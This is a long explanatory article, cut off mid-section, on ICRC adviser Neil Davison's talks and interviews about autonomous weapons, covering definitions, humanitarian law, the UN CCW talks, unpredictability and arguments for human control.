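# Neil Davison's talks and interviews on autonomous weapons

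## Who is Neil Davison, and what does he mean by an autonomous weapon?

Neil Davison is a scientific and policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that works to protect victims of war. Since the mid-2010s he has explained the ICRC's view of autonomous weapons to diplomats, engineers and the general public. He uses the term for weapons that, once a person has switched them on, select and strike targets with no further human action. Armed forces already have some, such as air defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Governments have argued at the UN since 2014 over whether such weapons need new international rules. Davison almost always speaks for the ICRC, so what he says in interviews is usually its policy, stated less formally.

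### Career and public appearances

Davison trained as a biologist and has a doctorate in peace studies. A speaker biography from Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), a conference at the Swiss technical university EPFL, describes his career. He researched arms control at the University of Bradford, then advised the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, on international security and diplomacy. He joined the ICRC in 2011, where he worked in the arms unit of the law and policy department and led the organisation's contribution to the UN debates on autonomous weapons.

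It is less certain that he still holds the post at the end of 2026. Davison (2023) gave his title as senior scientific and policy adviser in *AI's use deserves a humanitarian view*, a newspaper article of 30 October that year. *Neil Davison*, an undated profile page at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), still listed him as a senior adviser at the ICRC in February 2026.

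Most of his talks survive only as audio or as a line in a programme. The earliest traceable one is a talk he gave to diplomats in Geneva in April 2015, at an expert meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. Wareham (2015) recorded it in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. In 2019 Davison was a guest on Intercross, an ICRC podcast.

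The fullest record is *Stay In Command*, a 22-minute interview by SafeGround, a small Australian disarmament group that published a complete transcript. Only fragments of his other talks and interviews are in print. Foulkes's *Should robots fight our wars?* quotes a few sentences from her Inside Geneva podcast, and RCRC magazine's *What happens when machines can decide who to kill?* has extracts from a longer conversation. Davison also set out the case in writing in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, for the ICRC's website.

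| Date | Occasion | Audience | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2015 | CCW expert meeting, Geneva | Diplomats from 90 countries, academics, campaigners | Characteristics of autonomous weapons | No transcript; speaking points went up on the UN's site |
| 28 May 2019 | Intercross podcast | Listeners interested in humanitarian law | AI and the law of war, human control, ethics | Audio only |
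| 2019 | Beijing Xiangshan Forum | Officials, armed forces, experts | Science, technology and global security | His own later mention of it |
| 2020 | Applied Machine Learning Days, EPFL | Machine-learning researchers and engineers | Not recorded | Speaker biography |
| 3 March 2021 | SafeGround podcast | Australian public | Definition, law, ethics, human control, diplomacy | Full transcript |
| Second half of 2021 | Inside Geneva podcast | General public | Whether a treaty is needed | Audio and printed quotations |
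| Undated, 2021 or later | RCRC magazine podcast | Red Cross and Red Crescent readers | How the weapons work, law, ethics | Audio and printed quotations |
| Undated, 2021 or later | ICRC question-and-answer article | General public | The whole case for new rules | Full text |

### The ICRC and the law it guards

States gave the ICRC its mandate, which the ICRC (2025) describes as "exclusively humanitarian" and stemming from the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Those treaties are the core of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which limits how wars are fought and protects civilians and fighters who are out of action. In *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the ICRC also cites its mandate to promote and strengthen that law.

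Davison told SafeGround that the ICRC considers two connected things when it looks at weapons: the danger to civilians and to fighters no longer taking part, and whether the weapon or its use is compatible with IHL. There is little evidence from the field about a new technology, so the ICRC has to estimate the foreseeable harm. He was wary of claims made for new weapons, and said many such claims fail in practice and rest on "quite unrealistic scenarios".

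The ICRC's reading of the law carries weight because the organization is neutral in war, sees what weapons do to people, and seldom asks for new treaties. In the question-and-answer article, Davison calls it "the guardian of international humanitarian law" and says it does not recommend new rules lightly. But the ICRC's opinion does not bind any government. According to Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey all said at the April 2016 expert meeting that existing humanitarian law was sufficient to deal with autonomous weapons.

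Davison's argument rests on three rules of that law, all of which apply to the people who plan and carry out an attack.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at legitimate military targets. A gunner may fire on an enemy tank but not on the civilian bus behind it.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander may not flatten a full apartment block to destroy one parked army truck.
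- Precautions in attack: attackers must take practical steps to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if the situation changes. A drone pilot who sees children walk up to the target has to hold fire if their presence would make the strike disproportionate.

### How the CCW works

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty covering weapons that states regard as excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its main text contains little about particular weapons, and five separate protocols so far ban or restrict specific kinds. The ICRC's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2015) called the convention an important framework for the subject because it is grounded in IHL.

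Talks on autonomous weapons began there with three informal expert meetings, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Outside specialists gave presentations and states responded, but they did not negotiate. Under the 2015 mandate, reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair was to write up the discussion "under his or her own responsibility", so the report did not commit any government to anything. Attendance grew from 87 states to 90 and then 94. The third meeting recommended a more formal body, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is open to all interested states and to non-governmental organisations. It can agree recommendations but cannot adopt a treaty. Its final session under the current mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to a working paper from the ICRC (2026).

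Larger decisions go to a review conference, which meets every five years. The fifth was in December 2016, the sixth was in December 2021, and the seventh is due in November 2026. States can open negotiations on a new protocol only at a review conference or at the annual meetings of the treaty's members.

The major military powers take part in the CCW, but it takes these decisions by consensus, so any one state can block them. In 1996 the first review conference could agree only a weak protocol on landmines, and Canada then led willing states to a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997. After the third review conference failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway led a similar effort that produced a convention in 2008. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons know both precedents well.

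### The definition, step by step

An autonomous weapon, Davison told RCRC magazine, is one that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". "Selects" can suggest a machine weighing up its options. What he describes is a good deal simpler:

1. A person activates the weapon. They may know what kind of thing it will attack and roughly where it will operate, but they do not pick the particular target.
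2. Sensors on the weapon, such as cameras, radar or heat detectors, scan the surroundings.
3. Software compares what the sensors detect with a target profile, a stored pattern that stands for a type of target. Davison's examples are the shape of a tank, the speed and trajectory of an incoming missile, and the movement of a person. The ICRC adds infrared and radar signatures.
4. If the two match, the weapon strikes. No one confirms the target first.

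So "selecting" a target means finding a match. As Davison puts it in his question-and-answer article, "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user." In its 2021 position paper, the ICRC likewise states that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone, by contrast, looks at a particular truck and decides to fire at it now.

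Much of this definition depends on the target profile, which is general because it fits anything that produces the right pattern in the sensors. A profile for "tank" is a set of measurements, and an object that matches it may not be an enemy tank. The term was in use before the ICRC's 2021 paper. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British campaign group, proposed organising the debate around the concept because it lets people ask concrete questions about where the boundaries should lie.

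None of the four steps requires artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition: someone arms it, and the weight of a foot or a wheel on its pressure sensor later sets it off. Davison calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons". He also counts air defence systems in their autonomous modes and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a radar or an armoured vehicle. Operators watch many air defence systems closely and can switch them off, but a system that fires without needing their approval is still autonomous in this sense.

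### Why he leaves out "lethal"

The UN's documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Davison told SafeGround that the ICRC leaves out "lethal" and says "just autonomous weapon systems". He did not give a reason in that interview, but one follows from the definition, which is based on how a strike is triggered. That process is the same whether the strike kills someone, wounds them or destroys an empty radar station. Switzerland made this argument in 2016, when its delegates asked whether the word "lethal" was necessary, since less-than-lethal weapons raise similar questions and a state can also use force against property.

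In the same interview, Davison described autonomy as "a feature, it's not a specific category", and said that in theory a manufacturer could add it to any weapon. He described it as a method of using force. Earlier disarmament campaigns dealt with recognisable objects that a treaty could name, such as blinding lasers and cluster bombs. But a change of software or operating mode could allow a remotely controlled quadcopter, ground robot or uncrewed boat to find its own targets, and an inspector might not be able to tell the difference by looking at it. Rules for autonomous weapons therefore have to cover how people design and use them, as well as what they are.

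### The rival British definition

The UK defined the term very differently at the April 2016 meeting. Its delegates said a fully autonomous lethal weapon system would be "capable of understanding, interpreting and applying higher level intent and direction". It would understand what a commander wanted to do and why, have a sophisticated perception of its surroundings, and decide for itself to take or abort an action, "although a human may still be present". They also said the talks should exclude the highly automated weapons that armed forces already had.

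A ship's air defence gun left in automatic mode detects a fast object on a certain path, matches it to a profile and fires. The gun is an autonomous weapon under Davison's definition, but it falls far short of the British one because it cannot understand what the captain intends.

The two definitions lead to opposite answers about whether autonomous weapons exist. A year earlier, according to Wareham, the UK had said that they "do not exist and may never exist". In 2016 she counted more than a dozen other states that agreed they did not yet exist, including the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Germany, though not all of them shared the British definition. If the weapons do not exist, rules can wait, and the UK argued that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Egypt instead asked why it was difficult to ban something that nobody had. India complained that the definitions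 were "self-serving", put forward by states that wanted either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them.

Davison's definition is more useful than the British one for working out what the law should do about machines that armies are actually building. It covers weapons that the British definition is too demanding to include, such as one that could search a city for human targets by heat signature. The British definition does have the advantages of isolating the machine that most people picture when they hear "killer robot" and keeping defensive systems that protect ships and bases out of a possible ban.

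The ICRC's definition is awkward because it makes "autonomous weapons exist" almost trivially true, since air defences that meet it have been in service for years. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* said that autonomous weapons "are already a reality". Two months later Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that the two organisations described such weapons as under development but had not confirmed their use on the battlefield. The second statement makes sense only if it refers to newer and more mobile systems.

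Because the ICRC's definition is broad enough to include missile defences, the organisation can hardly ask states to ban all autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended prohibiting some of them and restricting the rest.

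## Why does he say these weapons are unpredictable, and why does that matter in law?

Davison's case for limits starts from his definition of autonomous weapons, which implies that the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, where or when. In his March 2021 interview with SafeGround, he called this "the root of the problem" and said the consequences are "always unpredictable to a degree". This is true even if the weapon works as its makers intended. Malfunctions, which he regards as normal in complex software, are a further risk.

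His reasoning in the interview goes like this:

1. What the weapon hits depends on what comes within range of its sensors, and the user cannot know all of that in advance.
2. The user therefore does not know exactly who or what the weapon will harm.
3. Without that knowledge, it is hard to assess the danger to civilians or to reduce it, and the law requires attackers to do both.

The argument is weak where it moves from soldiers not knowing the exact target to their being unable to judge the danger. An insurer does not know which houses will burn down next year, but can still estimate the losses well enough to set a premium. If soldiers could estimate the danger from autonomous weapons in the same way, not knowing the exact target would matter much less. Davison doubts that they can, for reasons to do with the software and the law.

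### What machine learning adds

Even a landmine has unpredictable effects, but Davison thinks machine learning makes the problem worse because it adds uncertainty about the weapon itself. In his question-and-answer article, he explains that developers train this software on data, from which it builds its own model of a task: "The software writes itself in a way." The result is often a "black box", meaning people struggle to predict, test or explain how it arrives at an output. He calls this "unpredictability by design". The user of a simple heat-seeking weapon does not know what will pass in front of it, but an engineer can say how it will respond to any given object, which may not be possible with a black box.

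He has two further worries about such software. The first is encoded bias, which has raised concerns about race, gender and sex in policing systems. He gives no military example, but one possibility is that software may learn to look for a certain style of local dress because most of the fighters in its training images wear it. His second worry is software that keeps learning during use, because a weapon may then behave differently a month after government lawyers approved it. According to the ICRC's legal paper of October 2025, a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or strikes targets.

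The ICRC's language on this has become stronger. In a chapter for a collection of expert papers from UNODA (2017), Davison wrote that software that learns or sets its own goals would "arguably be inherently unpredictable". In 2025, the ICRC compared using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". It concluded that machine-learning weapons of this sort would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore illegal even without a new treaty.

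That conclusion confuses explaining a system's errors with predicting how often they will occur. A manufacturer can test a black box on 100,000 images, count its mistakes and predict its error rate without being able to explain any of the mistakes. A better reason to call these weapons unpredictable is that a battlefield may not resemble the test. The ICRC paper notes that weather and time of day can affect sensors, and that an enemy will try to hack or deceive them. An error rate from a test range is a poor guide to performance against an enemy who is trying to cause errors.

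### From a specific decision to a general one

In his UNODA chapter, Davison argues that the people responsible for an attack cannot transfer their legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions to "a machine, computer program or weapon system". They have to judge each attack in its own circumstances. He told SafeGround that with most weapons, a person makes a very specific decision to hit a particular target at a particular time and place, whereas activating an autonomous weapon is a "generalized" decision, made with less knowledge of what will follow.

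The decision to attack also comes earlier with an autonomous weapon. A pilot who bombs an army truck at three in the afternoon can check whether there are children in the playground next to it. A commander who activates a loitering munition at ten in the morning, for a six-hour patrol, must decide then about a truck that the weapon may find at three. For this reason, Davison argued in 2017 that the legal review of such a weapon must demand very high confidence in its predictability and reliability. Predictability is knowledge of how the weapon will function in given circumstances and what effects will result. Reliability is knowledge of how consistently it functions as intended. A mine that explodes whenever someone steps on it is reliable but unpredictable, because nobody knows in advance who that will be.

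In 2025 the ICRC took this further, arguing that each strike by an autonomous weapon is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this reading, the user must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about where an attack begins and ends. If the entire patrol counted as one attack, a commander could weigh the total expected harm against the total military gain. The ICRC allows this only in part. If loitering weapons strike several radars as part of one assault on an air defence system, the commander may take into account what each strike contributes to the assault.

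More accurate sensors would not solve the whole problem, because an object's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. A tank is a military target by nature, but a civilian truck that an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while it serves a military use, such as carrying soldiers to the front. A camera could identify the truck perfectly without showing whether it is still in military use. People are even harder to judge, because there is no single agreed way to surrender. States even disagree about the white flag. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France take it to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as an offer to negotiate. The ICRC says that a weapon working from general target profiles cannot reliably interpret such signals. This part of the argument is the most likely to become outdated, since it assumes fairly crude pattern matching.

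Unpredictability also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A war crimes conviction may require proof of knowledge or intent. Davison wrote in the UNODA chapter that programmers may know nothing about the battlefield where the weapon is later used, and commanders may not know when or where it will strike. A court might still find a commander reckless for activating a weapon whose effects they knew they could not reasonably predict.

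### A worked example

The following figures are the author's own illustration and do not describe a real weapon. Suppose an autonomous weapon searches a stretch of road for military vehicles. It triggers on 95% of the military vehicles it scans and wrongly triggers on 1% of the civilian trucks. It scans each vehicle once and carries enough ammunition to strike every vehicle it triggers on. Both cases below have 3 military vehicles on the road and differ only in the number of civilian trucks.

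| | Busy road | Quiet road |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 3 | 3 |
| Civilian trucks | 200 | 2 |
| Expected correct strikes (95% of military vehicles) | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Expected wrong strikes (1% of trucks) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes | about 41% | about 0.7% |
| Chance of hitting at least one civilian truck | about 87% | about 2% |

On the busy road, two in five of the weapon's strikes would hit civilians, although a buyer who saw only the test results would think it was a good weapon. The weapon is the same in both columns, so a commander cannot judge from its accuracy alone whether using it would be lawful. The commander also needs to know what is on the road and how long the weapon will search, since more trucks will drive past if it stays active longer.

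The figures for hitting at least one truck are based on the optimistic assumption that errors are independent of each other. If the software misclassifies one model of canvas-covered truck as a troop carrier, the weapon may strike every truck of that model in a convoy.

In a similar case, the ICRC paper says that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Using the weapon on the busy road would clearly be indiscriminate under this test. The quiet road is less clear, because the ICRC does not say how likely such strikes must be before a user could reasonably expect them.

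The example also supports the other side of the argument, because a manufacturer could make the busy road as safe as the quiet one by cutting false triggers from 1% to 0.01%. Such an improvement is compatible with Davison's argument, but the commander would need good evidence that the lower rate holds on that road, on that day, against an enemy who may be using decoys.

### How armed forces live with the problem now

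The same reasoning explains why Davison can accept some weapons that meet his definition of autonomous. He told SafeGround that missile defence systems have very narrow tasks and fire only at objects, and that their users take steps to keep civilians and civilian aircraft out of the area while the systems are in autonomous mode. Nobody knows exactly when such a system will fire or at what, but these precautions keep that uncertainty from endangering civilians. Davison noted in his UNODA chapter that some systems that shoot down rockets and mortar shells also let an operator look at the incoming projectile on a screen and cancel the strike.

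Some loitering munitions raise more concern because they move around and search for targets. Davison says armed forces have generally used existing autonomous weapons, including these, against clear military targets such as radars and tanks, in places with few civilians. The ICRC reported in 2025 that almost all autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene, and that many are fixed in place.

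Mines show what happens without such limits. Most are unsupervised and cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, and they can stay armed long after the army has left. Once there are no military targets in the area, every strike hits the wrong target. Governments addressed part of the problem as early as 1907, in a treaty on naval contact mines that the ICRC cites as a precedent. It required mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

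The safety record of today's autonomous weapons depends heavily on where armies have chosen to use them, and armies can change that choice. In March, the ICRC (2026) warned of a trend towards loosening the limits on where armies use such weapons and against what targets. In 2021, Davison was concerned that mobile weapons would be used in towns, possibly against people.

### Are other weapons any more predictable?

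Many ordinary weapons have uncertain effects. Artillery shells scatter around the aim point, and a bus can pull up beside a target while a missile is in the air. If the law allows this, critics may fairly ask why it should treat autonomous weapons differently. The ICRC itself hedges, saying that the challenges "do not exist, or do not exist to the same degree" with weapons whose users pick the target.

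Autonomous weapons differ in kind from artillery in one way, which is that the choice of target is itself uncertain. A gunner who aims at a crossroads may not know which side of it the shell will land on, but can find out what is nearby and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make the same judgment about every place the weapon might search.

The difference in danger, though, is one of degree. An autonomous weapon that looks for tanks in one empty field for two minutes is a smaller threat to civilians than an artillery barrage on a town. Davison wrote in his UNODA chapter that lawyers may find "an acceptable level of predictability" in a stationary, supervised weapon with a single task in a simple environment, but may reach a very different conclusion about an unsupervised one that searches a wide area for many kinds of target. Unpredictability alone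 is therefore a reason to limit how people use autonomous weapons, but to rule one out altogether, Davison must also argue that its users cannot reduce the uncertainty to a tolerable level.

### Could autonomy spare civilians?

Some supporters of these weapons think machines compare favourably with human soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this case in the same UNODA volume. He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. He added that it feels neither fear nor anger and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person. He also mentioned the USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One suspected cause was that the crew, under stress, fitted new information to what they already believed. Arkin thought engineers could build robots without that weakness.

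Arkin had also worked on enforcing the law in software. His "ethical governor" blocks an attack unless a human commander has given an order that requires it and the attack breaks no prohibition in the law of war or the rules of engagement. He acknowledged that legal rules are abstract and can conflict, and that their terms mean different things in different contexts. In 2017 he thought the technology was "likely a decade or two away" from possible use in battle.

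The United States has made a more practical case. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW, lists five ways in which autonomy could reduce harm to civilians:

- weapons that destroy or disable themselves when they are no longer needed
- software that helps commanders notice civilians in hours of surveillance video
- better estimates of the damage an attack will do
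- automatic identification, tracking and engagement of targets
- robots and defensive systems that give soldiers under fire more time before they shoot back

Its most striking example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Similarly, Israel's 2019 statement *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies* mentions better precision and less collateral damage as possible advantages of autonomous weapons. In 2024, Israel told the UN Secretary-General that these weapons can help to uphold humanitarian law.

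Davison has a good reply to much of this because most of the American examples are not autonomous weapons in his sense. A person chose the bridge, and the laser guided the bomb to it. Software that searches video for civilians helps a human decide. These cases show that precision and information save lives, but armies can have both without leaving the choice of target to sensors.

Two of the examples are harder for him to dismiss. The CBU-105 is a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find and strike individual armoured vehicles, instead of scattering explosives over an area. The land-based Phalanx gun shoots down incoming rockets and shells. Both fit the ICRC's definition, and both may well harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. They also fit Davison's account of acceptable use, since they attack military objects, and the gun is defensive. The CBU-105 would still be dangerous on a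 road full of civilian trucks that its sensors might mistake for armour.

The two sides largely agree on what the user does not know. The United States (2020) listed, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. The two sides disagree about whether this is a legal problem. The United States (2019) argued that the technology could strengthen the implementation of humanitarian law, partly by reducing civilian casualties and making suspected violations easier to investigate.

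The ICRC has a legal answer to the claim that autonomous weapons would be more humane. Attackers must take all feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, so if another weapon would allow a person to step in and prevent civilian harm, the law may require them to use that one. But the same rule would favour an autonomous weapon if it harmed fewer civilians than anything else available. Neither Arkin nor the American paper offers a field comparison between autonomous weapons and human soldiers doing the same job as evidence that one would.

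The ethicist Karolina Zawieska, also writing in the UNODA volume, doubted that weapons would be designed humanely under military competition, because designers want a tactical advantage and may see little reason to limit a weapon's lethality. She also thought that weapons with a reputation for sparing civilians could make war easier to accept by making those who wage it feel less responsible.

### Evidence from Ukraine

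There is still little combat evidence on this question. Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision on a large scale, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that they have mostly used it to lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it. The ICRC does not count drones used this way as autonomous weapons, so their performance is of little use in judging Davison's argument.

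An attack on 6 July 2026 is closer to what he had in mind. Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators programmed the drones to fly to the station, where onboard software selected the final target, such as a propane tank. In the wreckage they found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they said the code showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts think these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop.

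The evidence comes from one side in the war. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the one that killed the three civilians. Meduza's summary gives no error rate for the system. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), a Spanish version of the investigation, also mentions experts who consider autonomous weapons safer.

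CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, spraying the area with shrapnel. Even if the investigators are right, then, the deaths do not show that the software mistook a civilian for a soldier. A remotely piloted drone could have crashed in the same way, and people decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. The attack is stronger evidence for Davison's point about surroundings. He was prepared to tolerate autonomous weapons that fire at missiles and radars in places without civilians, but if the Ukrainian account is correct, someone trained this one to look for propane tanks.

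## Why does he say people must keep control, and what would that control consist of?

If the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will strike, one obvious remedy is to keep a person in control of it. When Davison spoke at the CCW expert meeting in Geneva on 14 April 2015, many governments had already accepted this in general terms but disagreed about what control meant.

### The 2015 argument over a phrase

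Davison was one of four speakers that afternoon in a session on the characteristics of autonomous weapons. No copy of his speaking points has been found, and Wareham recorded what governments said in the session but not what Davison said. The best guide to the ICRC's position that week is its statement to the same meeting, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015).

The ICRC, which was not yet calling for a ban or a moratorium, asked governments to focus on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and to work out what makes human control of a weapon "meaningful or adequate". They would have to decide which controls a weapon needs, in which situations, and whether people should apply them while programming the weapon, while deploying it or at the moment of attack.

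"Meaningful human control" was already a popular phrase. By Wareham's count, 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate showed interest in it. But France called it "too vague" and suggested predictability might be a better approach. India had been sceptical the year before and now said "our doubts have deepened". Swiss delegates said words such as meaningful, effective, adequate and appropriate had "no meaning by themselves". Even Pakistan, which wanted a ban, was "equally confused".

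The United States preferred the term "human judgment". Its delegates said that people could read "meaningful human control" too narrowly and overlook what humans do while developing and buying a weapon. The choice of term matters in practice because a commander who studies the map, considers the law and then launches a weapon that operates for six hours has exercised judgment but may have no control over what happens in the fifth hour.

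Campaigners gave some governments another reason to be wary of the phrase "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought that a duty to keep such control would have the same result as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Article 36 saw the phrase as a way to structure the debate, and stressed in its *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (2015) that it was not a framework for developing such weapons. A state that did not want to rule out these weapons could reasonably suspect that accepting the phrase meant accepting a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a member group of the campaign, still treated the phrase as a placeholder that needed more precise content.

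### Someone has to answer for a wrongful strike

Davison's reasons for insisting on human control apply whichever phrase governments choose for it. One reason is legal responsibility. He told SafeGround that machine calculations "are not equivalent to human judgment, and they never will be". He was making a point about law rather than predicting the limits of computing power. The law binds people, so a drone with better software would still have no legal obligations, and nobody could put it on trial.

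*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) argues that the legal duties themselves also call for a person. Davison wrote the report with Vincent Boulanin, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson for SIPRI and the ICRC, though its views are the authors' own. The proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage, but the two have no common unit, so there is no formula for how many houses an attack on a bridge may destroy. Software can help estimate the harm, but the report argues that a person has to decide whether it is excessive.

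At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 that fed into the report, some experts argued that engineers might overcome these difficulties, and that users would need less control as weapons became more sophisticated. Others thought the law requires human judgment however good the technology gets. Davison clearly agrees with the second group, but according to his report, both groups would expect much the same precautions from users in practice.

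One objection to the argument from responsibility is that people can be responsible for things they do not control. In many countries, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite the owner did not order or expect. A treaty could likewise make whoever activates an autonomous weapon responsible for everything it hits. Israel's delegates made a similar argument in 2015. They said that such weapons would not really make decisions, since they "will operate as designed and programmed by humans", and that the people who develop and use them must make sure the weapons operate lawfully.

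A rule like this would work better for compensation than for blame. A government can pay for a bombed bus whether or not anyone chose to bomb it, but it seems unfair to convict a commander of a strike that the commander could neither foresee nor stop. People who rely on automated systems may also come to feel that the machine is responsible, a psychological problem that Boulanin and colleagues call the "moral buffer". So a person whom a treaty names as responsible may still not feel or act responsible.

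So Davison is right that responsibility requires some control. The argument does not show how much, which he called "the more difficult question".

### Why a decision to kill needs deliberation

His other reason is ethical. In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Davison (2018) wrote that ethics had often been "something of an afterthought" in the international talks. The post drew on a meeting of independent experts that the ICRC held in August 2017. Its central idea is human agency, which means that a person must actually make any decision to kill, injure or destroy.

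Davison says that what happens in a specific attack must be connected closely enough to what the person who activated the weapon intended. He does not think it is enough that "humans have developed, deployed and activated the weapon system". He therefore disagrees with the Israeli view, which counts human judgment at every stage up to the decision to use the weapon.

Davison told SafeGround that someone has to deliberate effectively about a decision to kill. Without that, he said, nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the person killed, whether soldier or civilian, and the process is dehumanising.

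Boulanin and colleagues say this deliberation requires a person who can give reasons that others can challenge, and who is free to hold back. For example, a sniper who may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier washing in a river can choose not to. A weapon that fires whenever its sensors find a match rules out that choice, unless a supervisor has the time and the means to stop it. It could be programmed to spare anyone carrying a white flag, but it still could not adapt as a person can to circumstances the programmers had not foreseen.

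The report also quotes Christof Heyns, who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings. Heyns told a CCW meeting in 2016 that people targeted in this way "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

Ethics enters the law through the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". The ICRC takes this to mean that a weapon is not legal just because no treaty prohibits it.

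In 2015, the Greek delegate asked what the legal basis would be for banning autonomous weapons if they could comply fully with humanitarian law. The delegate could think only of the Martens Clause, and doubted that such a general principle was enough to produce new binding rules.

Davison has pointed to opinion surveys in which people say that an algorithm should not decide who lives or dies. Surveys are some evidence of public conscience, but people may be picturing a robot from a film when they answer and have no view on a gun that shoots down missiles. The Martens Clause is more useful as a reason for governments to write a rule than as a rule that a court could apply to a particular weapon. Boulanin and colleagues similarly say that ethical concerns have often come before new legal limits on weapons and helped bring them about.

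### Does artillery meet the same standard?

If the ethical argument required someone to think about each person who dies, it would condemn much ordinary warfare. A gun crew shelling a map reference 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the individual soldiers there, but somebody decided to hit that place at that time and could say why. The user of an autonomous weapon has decided only that it should strike a certain kind of target if it finds one.

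Boulanin and colleagues call this "cognitive distancing", a gap in understanding between the decision and its consequences. They distinguish it from physical distance, which has long worried critics of armed drones. A drone pilot on another continent may watch a man for an hour before firing and learn a good deal about him, so a drone strike can involve less cognitive distancing than artillery fire.

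Some weapons that are not autonomous may also fail this standard. In some systems, software picks a target and a person approves the strike. An operator who has ten seconds to press "approve" has probably not deliberated in Davison's sense. If the person rubber-stamps the computer's choice, the authors say, the weapon is effectively an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. They have similar doubts about strikes that rely too heavily on data such as a mobile phone signal.

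Whether it is enough to deliberate when activating a weapon depends on the target. An officer who switches on a missile defence system for an hour can think through most of what matters beforehand, because incoming missiles have nobody on board. But an officer who sets a gun to fire at anyone crossing a field cannot, however hard they think, consider the particular man who later walks across, who may be a deserter on his way to surrender.

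A strict version of the ethical argument would require a person to reason about every use of force. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that this would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those aimed at uninhabited military targets such as rockets. Davison takes a less strict view, writing in 2018 that preserving human agency "doesn't necessarily exclude autonomy" but might rule out weapons that target people.

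His appeal to dignity does not by itself explain why an infantryman deserves more thought than a tank crew. If a weapon destroys a tank because the hull matched a profile, nobody has deliberated about killing the people inside, just as nobody has when a weapon selects an infantryman that way. The 2020 report concedes that the ethical concern can extend to inhabited vehicles and buildings. The distinction between people and objects is easier to defend on legal grounds, because a soldier's status can change within seconds and a tank's seldom does.

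### Three kinds of control

The 2020 report turns these principles into practical limits. Its authors ask two things of the user: reasonable certainty about what the weapon will do in the place where it operates, and real influence over the specific attack. They accept that designers and planners exercise some control too, but do not think that earlier involvement can replace control at the point of use. They group the measures into three overlapping kinds:

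- Control over the weapon limits what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect, and provides a way to switch it off.
- Control over the environment keeps civilians out of the area, or confines the weapon to places where there are none.
- Control through human-machine interaction allows people to supervise the weapon and intervene, which requires that they understand how it will behave.

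In a hypothetical case, a commander expects enemy armour on a road that passes three kilometres from a town, and has an armed drone that can search for vehicles on its own for up to four hours.

The commander would first set limits on the weapon itself. Its target profile should cover tanks and exclude lorries, which civilians also drive. A programmed boundary can keep the drone away from the town, and a timer can end the search after 20 minutes instead of four hours. If the drone crosses the boundary or malfunctions, it should shut down or return to base.

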